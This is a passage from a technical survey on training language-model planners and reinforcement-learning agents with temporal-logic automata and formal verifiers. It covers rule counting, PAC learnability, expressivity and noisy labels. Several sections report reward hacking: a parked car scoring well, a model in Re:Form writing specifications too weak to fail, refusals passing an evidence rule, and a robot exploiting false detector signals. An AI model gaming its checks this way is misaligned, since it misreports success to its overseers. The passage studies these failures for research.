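Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 3,000 pairs. Pairs are easy to make this way, since ten responses to one task give up to 45 of them. During training, the researchers regularly asked the model for new plans and checked them against the 15 rules. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%, or from nine rules to more than thirteen, on both the training tasks and the tasks held back for validation.

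They also ran the controllers in Carla, a driving simulator. They recorded which propositions were true and which actions the vehicle took, and checked these records against the first five rules. After fine-tuning, a larger share of runs satisfied each of the five.

The same 15 rules provided both the labels and the main score, so the rise to 90% shows that the model learned to satisfy these rules, but not necessarily to drive better. The fine-tuned model was compared only with the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether human labels, or simply training on the plans that passed every rule, would have done as well.

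### What a count of rules rewards

Counting gives every rule the same weight, but some of the rules overlap. Turning right on red in front of a car coming from the left breaks three of them: the rule above, one against turning either way when a car is coming from the left, and one about right turns without a green light. Turning right into the path of a pedestrian may break only one. A plan that never checks for pedestrians can therefore rank above one that never checks for cars, though nobody chose that order.

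A plan that does nothing also scores well. Most of the rules forbid something, and a vehicle that never moves cannot do what they forbid:

| Rule | Formula | A vehicle that always stops |
|---|---|---|
| No right turn with a car from the left or a pedestrian on the right | G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right) | satisfies it |
| No going straight without a green light | G(¬green light → ¬go straight) | satisfies it |
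| After a stop sign, stop at some point | G(stop sign → F stop) | satisfies it |
| After a green light, move at some point | G(green light → F ¬stop) | breaks it |

A vehicle that stays parked satisfies 12 of the 15 rules, breaking only the three that require movement. That is 80%, compared with the language model's average of 60% before training, so staying parked would often have ranked above the model's early plans. The trained model scored more than 90%, so it did not learn simply to stay parked, though it might have if fewer rules had required movement.

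The stop-sign rule is also weak because "eventually" sets no deadline. A vehicle that drives past the sign and stops at the next junction satisfies the rule.

Similar behaviour has appeared in software verification. In *Re:Form* (2025), a language model wrote formal specifications for existing code and was rewarded when a verifier confirmed that the code met them. The model learned to write specifications so weak that almost any code would pass. *Re:Form* therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification.

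### The world model and the road

Yang and colleagues prove that if the world model includes every change the real system allows, any rule the checker confirms also holds when the controller runs in the real system. This is because a real run that broke the rule would also be a run of the world model, so the checker would have found it.

No one can list every change that might happen on a road. If the vocabulary has no word for a cyclist, the checker cannot find a run in which the vehicle hits one. A cautious designer can allow every transition between the listed situations, but this takes much more computation and still leaves out the cyclist. The method also assumes that every action succeeds, so it treats a vehicle that outputs "stop" as having stopped, even on ice.

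The paper's definition of the joint system also differs in timing from the NuSMV code printed in the appendix. In the definition, the controller observes the road and acts in the same instant, so no car can arrive between observing and turning. The code sets the next action from the current observation and lets cars appear at any step. Read literally, it would allow even the improved controller to turn in front of a car that had just arrived.

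The proof also covers only the plan that was checked, not the plans that the fine-tuned model writes next. Those plans satisfy around 90% of the rules on average, and many still break at least one, so a cautious user would check each plan before using it. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Biswas, 2024) reduces the checking needed for robot programs by proving that a combination of verified plans also satisfies the safety specifications, so the combined plan needs no separate check. Fine-tuning on the verification results improved the probability of a compliant plan by 30 percent.

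### Verifiers as rewards for robot planners

Among later papers that use formal feedback, *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DPO and takes all its labels from a planning program. *RLSF* (2024) uses the detailed output of a symbolic reasoning tool to give feedback on individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. *LAD-VF* (2025) uses formal feedback to improve the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

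Several studies from 2026 turn the verifier's result into a numerical reward and train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, compares their rewards, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It needs no reward model. *SLoSa* (2026) notes that a group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal.

*SLoSa* trains small language models to plan for robots and handles the problem of counting rules well. A plan in the wrong format earns −1 and a successful plan earns 1. Other plans fall into intervals between the two, ordered by how severe the failure is. Within an interval, a classical planning program ranks plans by how far they end up from the goal. A plan with a less serious failure therefore always scores higher than one with a more serious failure, even if the latter gets closer to the goal. Because the planner finds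 a route using the actual actions, walls don't distort the distance as they do in RLAF. The method requires a complete formal description of what every action does.

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes explicit temporal constraints in its specifications. It uses planning problems written in PDDL3, a version of the standard Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) that can express rules such as "no block is ever on top of a fragile block". The four domains are stacking blocks, running a ferry, carrying objects with grippers and tightening nuts in a safe order. The language model first learns from plans that the validation program VAL has confirmed, then trains with GRPO on rewards derived from formal verification. Fan and colleagues report that their models plan more safely than much larger commercial ones.

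A classical planner wrote the example plans. The paper argues that a language model is still useful because planners slow down exponentially as problems grow and accept only rigid input formats, while a language model can also read a problem in plain English.

That advantage depends on the model learning something that transfers to new problems. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion parameters on a dataset of 40,000 solved problems from ten PDDL domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains. They then trained a model with GRPO, using VAL as the source of rewards, after one epoch of supervised training. Performance in the familiar domains levelled off at around 80% after about half as many epochs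 as supervised training took, but it stayed at zero in the two new ones.

The results of the two studies are compatible because Fan and colleagues define generalisation across domains as solving unseen problems from any domain in a given collection, which is easier than solving problems from a domain absent from training. Belcamino and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when they replaced meaningful names with arbitrary symbols, which suggests that their model had learned the vocabulary of its ten domains more than how to plan.

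The reward values may not have helped. A valid plan earned 1, a plan with legal actions that missed the goal earned 0.1, a plan that VAL could not read earned 0, and a plan with an impossible action earned −0.1. An unreadable plan therefore earned more than a serious attempt with one impossible action, and a short plan of legal actions that achieved nothing earned more than either. Still, changing the reward values alone would probably not have fixed performance on the new domains, since VAL never scored any plans for them during training.

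### Checking the answer or checking the order of events

Training with VAL is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced and that now covers a common way of training reasoning models. In RLVR, a program v(x, y) takes the place of the reward model, and training maximises

E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The program is usually simple. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists exact-match answers in mathematics, unit tests for code and checks of the output format as typical examples.

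A temporal-logic formula can also serve as v, so automaton feedback and RLVR overlap, but in practice they mostly check different things. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one gives the same reward to every response that reaches the correct answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. A temporal specification can require that the agent search before it answers, or that it close every file it opens. VAL falls between the two because it checks both whether each action is possible at its place in the plan and whether the plan reaches the goal. According to *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), most existing RLVR methods reward only the outcome, which leaves intermediate steps and tool use poorly constrained.

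Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measured how far the two kinds of check can disagree. They tested language models as agents that call tools (external programs such as a search function) and gave each agent a procedure to follow. A first-order version of LTL over finite runs expresses the rules. For example,

G(search → F cite)

means that a citation must follow every search. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. In one of their tasks the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that breaks rules with a total weight of 10 scores 0.78.

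Without special training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs, but its average compliance was only 0.74. Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance of 0.87 but was correct in just 43% of runs. The most common failures were in the order of calls, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. A reward for correct answers would have done little to correct this. How much it matters depends on the task. A shortcut that gives the right number may be harmless in arithmetic, but skipping a check for dangerous drug interactions is not.

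### Training a tool-using agent on temporal rules

Elkoussy and Perez then used the compliance score as a reward for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. The training set had 300 examples with three to seven tool calls each. The tools performed simple integer operations under names such as "tool_a", so the model could not guess an answer from general knowledge. GRPO sampled 16 runs per example. The reward had three parts:

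- Compliance with the rules counted for half.
- The answer counted for a quarter, with a small credit for a wrong answer in the right format.
- Similarity to a reference run counted for the remaining quarter.

A run that makes every call correctly but reports a wrong number earns 0.775, while a run that reports the correct answer but breaks every rule and looks nothing like the reference earns about 0.25.

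| Test | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark, 360 tasks | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |
| Two procedures left out of training, 39 tasks | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names, 39 tasks | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |

After training, the average number of tool calls on the full benchmark fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model repeated calls without making progress, while the trained model followed the procedure in order. It still failed every task that combined nested loops with branching.

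These are large gains from a small training set, and the improvement on unfamiliar procedures suggests that the model learned more than fixed sequences of calls. It is less clear how much of the gains came from temporal logic. The other half of the reward already favoured correct answers and runs that stayed close to the reference, and the main comparison is with the untrained model, not with one trained on that half alone. The researchers also generated the rules automatically from the reference runs. They acknowledge that experts would have to write the rules outside a benchmark, where there may be no reference runs.

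The same formulas can be used without training, to check each tool call before it runs. Compliance improved for five of seven models when the system blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent insisted. Gemma-4-31B's compliance rose from 0.79 to 0.96. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations gave three of the seven models their lowest compliance across the three settings, apparently because it left the agent no chance to recover.

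In another of their experiments, a model could also satisfy a rule by doing nothing, as a parked car can. The rule required every name, file path or number in an answer about a code repository to have appeared in some tool's output, so an answer with none of these satisfied it automatically. When the researchers told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, more answers satisfied the rule, but for the two larger models most of the additional passing answers were refusals.

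An agent can also earn rewards from an automaton without learning to track the automaton's state. In the product MDP, the agent sees that state at every step, but a language model has to infer it from the text so far. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) includes a preliminary test in which a hidden automaton determined the reward and the agent chose one action at a time without writing out any reasoning. The agent learned the local part of the task but not the running count that the automaton kept. On the counting task, reward did not trend upward over 300 training iterations with three random seeds. Probes, small classifiers used to predict the automaton's state from the model's internal activity, did about as well before the agent's training as after it. An agent that could write down the count as it went might have done better.

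## Which behaviours can be specified and learned this way

Some tasks need an automaton far larger than the four-state one for key–chest–fire, and others have no finite automaton at all. A task can also be specified exactly but still be hard to learn, because its formula depends on events too rare to appear in any realistic amount of training.

### Order, avoidance, response, repetition and deadlines

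Temporal logic suits requirements about which events happen and in what order. The table lists five common kinds, with the number of states in the smallest DFA that checks each one over finite runs:

| Kind | Example | Formula | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps | Take the key, then open the chest | F(key ∧ F chest) | 3 |
| Avoidance | Never touch fire | G ¬fire | 2 |
| Response | Whenever somebody asks for coffee, eventually deliver it | G(request → F coffee) | 2 |
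| Repetition | Be at the charger on at least three steps | F(charge ∧ X F(charge ∧ X F charge)) | 4 |
| Deadline | Deliver coffee at most three steps after each request | G(request → (coffee ∨ X coffee ∨ XX coffee ∨ XXX coffee)) | 5 |

The DFA for the response requirement records only whether a request is outstanding. It doesn't count requests, because one delivery answers all earlier ones. With a deadline, the automaton also needs a timer for the oldest unanswered request and a failure state, so a deadline of k steps takes k + 2 states. A requirement that something happen infinitely often, such as G F charge, needs a Büchi automaton instead.

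Some standard control problems need only one proposition. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write "keep the pole balanced on the cart" as G up, "drive the car up the hill" as F goal, and "swing the pendulum up and hold it there" as F G up. Shao adds sequences of conditional tasks to the list of suitable objectives.

Fixed durations are clumsier. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms in LTL. Other specification languages can write it more briefly, but the smallest DFA still has 102 states.

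### How quickly automata grow

Suppose a task has ten subgoals and the agent can reach at most one of them per step. If the order is fixed, the automaton only has to record how many subgoals are complete, which takes 11 states. If the agent may complete them in any order, the automaton has to record which ones are complete, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The number of states can't be judged from the length of the formula, since the formula for the any-order task, F g₁ ∧ F g₂ ∧ … ∧ F g₁₀, has just ten terms.

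A partial order falls in between. If each of five keys must come before its own chest, each key-chest pair is at one of three stages, so the automaton has 3⁵ = 243 states.

On a grid of 100 squares, the product MDP has 1,100 states if ten subgoals must be completed in a fixed order and 102,400 if they can be completed in any order. The number of counterfactual updates per step would rise from 11 to 1,024. A neural network can receive the automaton's state as ten yes-or-no inputs, one per subgoal. This may help it generalise from one combination of subgoals to another, but it can still do badly on combinations that were rare in training.

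Combining requirements can multiply the sizes of their automata. If the robot must also answer every request for coffee, the 11 states become 22 and the 1,024 become 2,048. Adding "never touch fire" adds only one failure state, which all violations share. Brafman and colleagues keep one DFA per formula, which avoids building the large table, but the agent can still encounter just as many combinations of states.

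### Every second step

Suppose a robot must check a gauge at every even step and may do as it likes at odd ones. A DFA needs three states for this: one for "the next step is odd", one for "the next step is even" and one for failure. LTL can't express the requirement at all. With p for "checks the gauge", a natural attempt over infinite runs is

X p ∧ G(p → XX p),

which makes p true at step 2 and then at every second step after that. But it asks too much. If the robot happens to check the gauge at step 3, the formula obliges it to check at steps 5, 7, 9 and so on forever.

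A designer can easily work around this gap between LTL and DFAs by drawing the automaton directly or using the richer logic of Brafman and colleagues. A simpler option is to add a clock to the labelling function, with a proposition *even* that is true at even steps. The requirement is then G(even → p).

### Counting without a limit

Suppose a robot may collect as many parcels as it likes and must then deliver exactly that many. No finite automaton can check this. Take any DFA with 50 states. There are 51 possible parcel counts from 0 to 50, so two of them, say 20 and 30, must lead to the same state. If the robot then delivers 20 parcels, the DFA either accepts both runs or rejects both, but only the run with 20 collected parcels is correct.

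If the robot can carry at most 50 parcels, a DFA with 102 states is enough. Without a limit, a program that ranks finished runs could still compute preference labels easily by keeping the count in a variable, but RLAF's reward model and policy would need the count too.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a memory of unlimited size in which the machine can add and remove symbols only at the top. In one of their tasks, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. On the way out, the machine puts the direction of each move on the stack. On the way back, it checks that each move is the opposite of the direction at the top, then removes that direction.

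Adding a stack gives the policy many more situations to distinguish. For routes of up to ten steps in four directions, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top k symbols. With k = 1 there are five possibilities (four directions and an empty stack), which is enough in the maze because the top symbol alone determines the next move. In other tasks, the best policy may depend on symbols deeper in the stack. The researchers give a procedure for checking this, though in practice it requires a limit on the size of the stack.

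In experiments with Q-learning, an agent that observed only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, while one that observed the whole stack learned it only in the 5 × 5 maze.

They also tested counting reward automata, an earlier extension that uses counters instead of a stack. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so these automata can express more than those with a single stack. To remember a route, however, the automaton had to encode it as a single number, which grew exponentially with the route's length. One such agent succeeded only in the smallest maze, and another, which also made counterfactual updates, never succeeded. The researchers suspect that changing this number took so long that episodes hit their time limit, which would mean the poor results mostly reflect the slow encoding. On a task that only required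 matching two counts, a counter-based agent did about as well as the best stack-based one.

### More detailed propositions

First-order temporal logic adds a different kind of expressive power. *Do It for HER* gives the example of a warehouse robot that must reach a particular light object. The condition is

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ ID = H123 ∧ weight < 10.

This whole condition is part of the formula, and a general-purpose solver evaluates it, so the designer can send the robot to another shelf by changing x₀ and y₀ without writing new code. In ordinary LTL, the condition would be one proposition, and someone would have to write code for it in the labelling function.

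The full logic includes quantifiers and operators that compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step. These can make basic questions about a formula undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. Some kinds of data also have no suitable solver. *Do It for HER* therefore uses a restricted version that still translates into a DFA. This version describes individual states in more detail, but its memory of the past is as limited as before, so it would not help the robot with the unlimited parcels.

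Visible constants also let the learning algorithm use failed runs. When the robot fails to reach (x₀, y₀), the algorithm can replace those coordinates with the ones it did reach and treat the run as a success for that other goal. This is called hindsight experience replay. In the paper's continuous-control tests, a version adapted to these formulas was essential for tasks with complex goals.

### Quality and style

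Politeness is harder to express as a formula. A designer can require a greeting at the start of a conversation and forbid every word on a list of insults, but a reply that meets both conditions can still be curt. The designer could instead train a classifier to recognise politeness and use its output as a proposition. The formula is then G polite, where G means "always" and the definition of politeness comes entirely from the classifier.

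Degrees of quality are also hard to express with a formula that is either true or false of a run. An automaton can record a few grades, such as no spills, one spill, two spills and more than two, and a scoring rule can rank runs by grade. This works if somebody can say what separates one grade from the next. It helps little with prose style, where people often agree that one paragraph is better than another but can't state the rule.

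### Trade-offs and properties of a whole policy

Many designers want a policy with a lower risk of fire to always rank higher, with speed mattering only between policies with equal risk. Ranking single runs this way is easy, but no fixed penalty produces this ranking for policies in an environment that involves chance.

Suppose each fire counts as 1,000 extra steps. A policy that takes 100 steps with a 1% risk of fire then has an expected total of 110 steps, and one that takes 80 steps with a 2% risk has an expected total of 100, so the riskier policy ranks higher. A penalty of 10,000 steps corrects this case, but an 80-step policy with a 1.1% risk still ranks higher than the safer one, with a total of 190 against 200. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) shows that some orderings with strict priorities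 of this kind cannot be reproduced by any way of assigning each policy a number. In practice a large penalty is often good enough, since it gives the wrong ordering only when the difference in risk is small.

Scores for individual runs can't express a preference for consistency alone, whether they come from an automaton, a reward machine or a neural network. Suppose a designer wants delivery times to vary as little as possible, whatever their average. A robot that always takes 5 minutes and a robot that always takes 15 are then both better than one that takes 5 or 15 minutes with equal probability. If a scoring rule gives f(5) to a 5-minute run and f(15) to a 15-minute run, the unpredictable robot's average score is halfway between the two, so it can't be lower than both.

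The problem goes away if the goal is changed so that each delivery should take close to 10 minutes, because each run can then lose points for its distance from 10. The problem arises only when the value of one run depends on what the policy does in other runs. Subramani and colleagues give another example, in which the designer wants an outcome to occur with probability at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far above 0.5 it goes. An average score that rewards increases below 0.5 must also reward increases above it.

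### Comparing the formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective, in all 289 ordered pairs. They count one formalism as able to express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Two formalisms that lead to the same optimal policy count as different if they rank the other policies differently. They chose this test because training often stops short of the optimal policy, in which case the ranking of the other policies matters.

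These are the results for the formalisms closest to automaton feedback:

| Formalism | How it values a policy | Example of what it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected discounted sum of rewards, each based on the latest transition | Some rankings that reward machines can express |
| Reward machines | The same, but rewards also depend on the machine's state | Rankings that require a sudden jump in value when a policy changes slightly |
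| LTL | Probability that the formula is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Limit-average rewards | Average reward per step in the long run | A preference between policies that differ only early in a run |
| Any function of the trajectory | Expected value of the number given to each run | Indifference above a threshold probability |

Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can. Reward machines and LTL can each express things that the other cannot. LTL fails on the three policies because each produces a single run when nothing is random. A formula is either true or false of that run, so at least two of the three policies must tie. The last formalism in the table can express everything that the four above it can, but Subramani and colleagues consider such general functions too hard to optimise in most cases.

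They also point out that many reward-learning methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, implicitly assume a Markov reward. RLAF's reward model also receives the automaton's state, which puts it in the same class as reward machines. Learning from rankings doesn't extend that class.

The study covers only policies that choose actions from the current environment state, with no memory. This is an odd restriction for tasks such as key–chest–fire, which require memory. Subramani and colleagues note that every result of the form "A cannot express B" still holds when policies may use memory, but some positive results fail.

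### Exact and approximate expression

Some of these results matter less if a close approximation will do. Consider a robot that must stay at home forever, G home. At each step it leaves with some probability, and it never returns. As an alternative to the formula, a designer could pay 1 − γ for every step at home, so that a robot that never leaves has a value of exactly 1:

| Chance of leaving at each step | Probability of G home | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | Discounted value, γ = 0.9999 |
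|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

Under LTL, any chance of leaving home lowers the value from 1 to 0. A discounted reward changes gradually, so it can't reproduce this sudden drop. With γ = 0.9999, the discounted value is close to 0 for a robot that leaves once in 100 steps, but not for one that leaves once in a million. Whether this difference matters depends on the application. A robot that stays home for a million steps on average may be good enough for a household, but perhaps not for a nuclear plant.

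LTL's failure to rank three policies is harder to fix by approximation. If the right values are 0, 0.5 and 1, a single formula must give two of the policies the same value, and tuning cannot bring it closer. The usual remedy is to attach numbers to several formulas, which turns the objective into a reward machine. Approximation also doesn't resolve the examples about consistency and threshold probabilities, because an average over runs is far from the desired ranking.

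Subramani and colleagues prove that any function of the trajectory can be written as a function of an ordinary discounted return, but the result depends heavily on computing the return exactly. They choose rewards so that no two trajectories have the same return. For example, if γ = 0.1 and the reward for each kind of transition is a different digit from 1 to 8, the return is a decimal number whose digits list the entire run. A computer that stores about 16 digits would lose everything after roughly the first 16 steps. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest repeating the comparison with limits on precision.

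### What can be learned with a guarantee

The standard guarantee on how much experience an agent needs to learn a policy for a given formula is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In every environment, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

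Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that an LTL formula has a PAC learning algorithm if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether the formula is true. For example, a ∧ X a, which means "a is true for the first two steps", is finitary. F goal and G ¬fire are not, because a goal or fire that has not yet occurred may still occur, however long the run has lasted. F(key ∧ F chest) ∧ G ¬fire therefore has no PAC guarantee over infinite runs either.

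The proof uses a pair of environments with three states each. The agent starts in state g and wants to reach h, so the formula is F h. It has two actions:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action a₁ | moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g | moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g |
| Action a₂ | moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g | moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g |

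State q is a trap. In either environment, an agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep trying forever, while an agent that always takes the wrong action never reaches h.

Until the learner has seen at least one move out of g, the two environments look identical, and it can only guess. In N samples, the probability of seeing such a move is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a million and 10,000 samples, that is about 1%. To keep the failure probability below δ in both environments, any algorithm needs at least

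log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Both environments always have three states and two actions, so no formula based on ε, δ and the size of the environment can put a ceiling on the number of samples. Being able to sample any state and action at will doesn't help, since the theorem covers that case too.

The same two environments work for G ¬q ("never enter the trap"). For other formulas that are not finitary, Yang and colleagues replace the three states with longer chains and choose the labels so that one rare move decides whether the formula is true.

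A time limit removes this difficulty. If the agent must reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability about 0.0001. The wrong action is almost as good as the right one, so a learner that guesses is still within any reasonable tolerance. In general, an agent can learn a finitary formula by ordinary reinforcement learning over H steps, with a reward that depends on whether the formula is true, and PAC algorithms exist for that problem.

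Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, on examples of this kind. When they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in the three-state example, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply, as the theorem predicts. The algorithms did learn when p was not too small.

RLAF can miss rare events because it learns from sampled trajectories. If a passage catches fire once in a million crossings, RLAF's batch will almost certainly contain no fire, so human judges watching the same trajectories would miss it too. A model checker with a correct description of the passage would find the possibility of fire because it analyses the description instead of sampling trajectories.

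### Ways around the theorem

One response is to change the objective. Most experiments already give episodes a fixed time limit, which turns "eventually reach the goal" into "reach the goal before time runs out", a finitary formula. The policy may then need to know how much time is left, and an automaton that tracks the time needs extra states.

Discounting has a similar effect. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proved that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is *uniformly continuous*, meaning that for every tolerance ε there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. If a reward machine gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.99, everything after step H adds at most 0.99ᴴ/0.01 to the score. This bound falls below 0.1 when H is 688, so the first 688 steps determine the score to within 0.1. F goal has no such H, because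 two runs can agree for any number of steps before one reaches the goal and the other never does.

They also proved a version that accounts for computing time. If a program can calculate the objective's score to any desired accuracy, the objective is PAC-learnable with a finite amount of computation. The two results cover reward machines, a discounted variant of LTL, and the rewards that Bozkurt and colleagues derive from a formula. Those derived rewards match the original formula only as their parameters approach a limit, though, and the guarantee applies at fixed parameter values, so it covers a substitute objective.

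How well the substitute works depends on the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no general translation of "reach the goal" into discounted rewards preserves optimal policies, or even near-optimal ones. A high enough discount factor may work in a given environment, but the designer would have to know the environment to choose it.

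Extra knowledge about the environment can also make PAC algorithms for LTL possible. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05. If an action has never led from g to q in 100 attempts, it probably cannot, because a possible transition would go unseen that long at most 0.6% of the time. Palasamudram and colleagues list other quantities that would work in place of the minimum probability, such as how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour. A designer may well know the minimum probability in a simulator, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it for a city street.

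Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 method that runs for a given time and then returns a policy, along with a bound on how far that policy may be from the best one. In a difficult environment, the bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

The last option is to give up any deadline for learning. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm works in stages. At stage k it assumes that the minimum transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that assumption, with tolerance and failure probability also set to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is one in a million, the assumption is correct from stage 20 onwards. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies without memory, so there is a positive gap between the optimal ones and the next best. Once the tolerance is below that gap, any of these policies that is near-optimal must be exactly optimal.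 The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

From some stage on, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. This result is for "reach the goal", but it extends to all of LTL because satisfying a formula amounts to reaching a set of product states from which success is certain. On standard benchmarks, optimal policies reportedly appeared quickly. But when this stage begins depends on the minimum probability and the gap between policies. Neither is available to the agent, so someone watching the training cannot tell whether the stage has been reached.

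## Connecting the symbols to the world and writing the right specification

The learning guarantees above assume that the labelling function is correct and that the formula means what its author intended. Both depend on people, and an error in either affects every reward or preference label the automaton computes.

### A detector that sees keys everywhere

Suppose the robot has a camera, and its classifier wrongly reports *key* on 5% of the steps without a key. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 such steps is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A single error permanently moves the automaton from q₀ to q₁.

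Missing the real key does less harm than a false *key*. If the classifier misses it 5% of the time, the robot can wait on the key's square for another step, and two misses in a row happen once in 400 times. A false *fire* is as permanent as a false *key*. If the classifier falsely reports *fire* on 5% of steps, the automaton will reject about 92% of safe 50-step runs. A classifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the automaton will work. A designer also needs to know which single errors move the automaton into a state it can't leave.

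RLAF's preference labels also become less reliable. If two 50-step runs never reach the key, the automaton still ends in q₁ on both with probability 85%. The program then credits each run with a subgoal and measures its distance to the chest instead of the key. It labels the run that ended nearer the chest as preferred, so the reward model learns to reward going straight to the chest.

A simple fix is to count the key only after two reports in a row. This requires the robot to spend one extra step on the key's square and cuts the chance of a false advance in 50 steps from 92% to about 11%. But the fix works only because the errors are independent. A camera that mistakes a brass lamp for a key will probably do so on every step while the lamp is in view.

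### Learning to exploit the errors

Training can turn an occasional error into a strategy. Suppose the robot stands next to the chest, the key is eight squares away, γ is 0.9, and a reward machine pays 1 for opening the chest after taking the key. With a perfect detector, the robot should fetch the key. With the detector above, it does better to stand still until a false *key* moves the machine to q₁, and then open the chest. Waiting has a value of

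0.05 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

Setting out for the key is worth only about 0.28, even if the robot turns back as soon as the detector misfires on the way. The trained robot therefore never fetches the key, although the machine records a success nearly every time. The lamp would be even easier to exploit. If it is closer than the key, the robot can learn to visit the lamp and then the chest, and collect the full reward in every run.

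In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of failure with a simulated robot arm. They trained a network on labelled recordings to predict the rewards for whole tasks, then trained an agent on those predictions. The agent earned a high return by the network's estimate but almost none by the true labels. The network was a reward model, not a labelling function, but an agent can exploit errors in either.

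### Learning what the propositions mean

Li and colleagues use the network as a baseline for a more careful approach. They first train a classifier to recognise each atomic proposition. Any reward machine over those propositions can then run on the classifier's output, and the agent trains on the resulting rewards without seeing the true labels. Some of them had already studied reward machines with noisy labels in 2024.

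They tested two environments. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid, shown to the agent as an image, with six coloured circles and triangles in random places. Its classifier learned from 5,000 runs of 100 steps by a random policy. In DrawerWorld, a gripper handles three boxes and two drawers, and the researchers steered it by hand to record 350 runs. No run involved more than one box, apart from a few accidental bumps. The table gives returns under the true labels:

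| Task | Average return in the recordings | Best return in the recordings | Agent with learned propositions | Agent with learned whole-task rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Visit all six objects in a set order of colours | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoid triangles | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
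| Lift the red box and hold it | 41.7 | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box, in a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed this. Examples of "red" and "triangle" are common even in random runs, while those of a complete task are rare, so a classifier for propositions has far more examples to learn from than a network that predicts rewards for whole tasks.

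The agent still needed help to reach the rewards. From the same recordings, Li and colleagues estimated how soon the agent could make each proposition true or false from any state. They combined these estimates into a shaping potential, taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". Without this potential, the agent scored zero on every DrawerWorld task. But if a red circle and a blue triangle are both nearby, taking the smaller value can make a red triangle seem nearby too, even when there isn't one.

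With Ng and colleagues' form of shaping, such an error could slow learning but not change the optimal policy. Li and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because learning went much better without it, though they acknowledge that this gives up some of the theory. Omitting it adds a reward of (1 − γ)Φ for each step spent in a state with potential Φ, so an agent can gain a little by staying near a goal.

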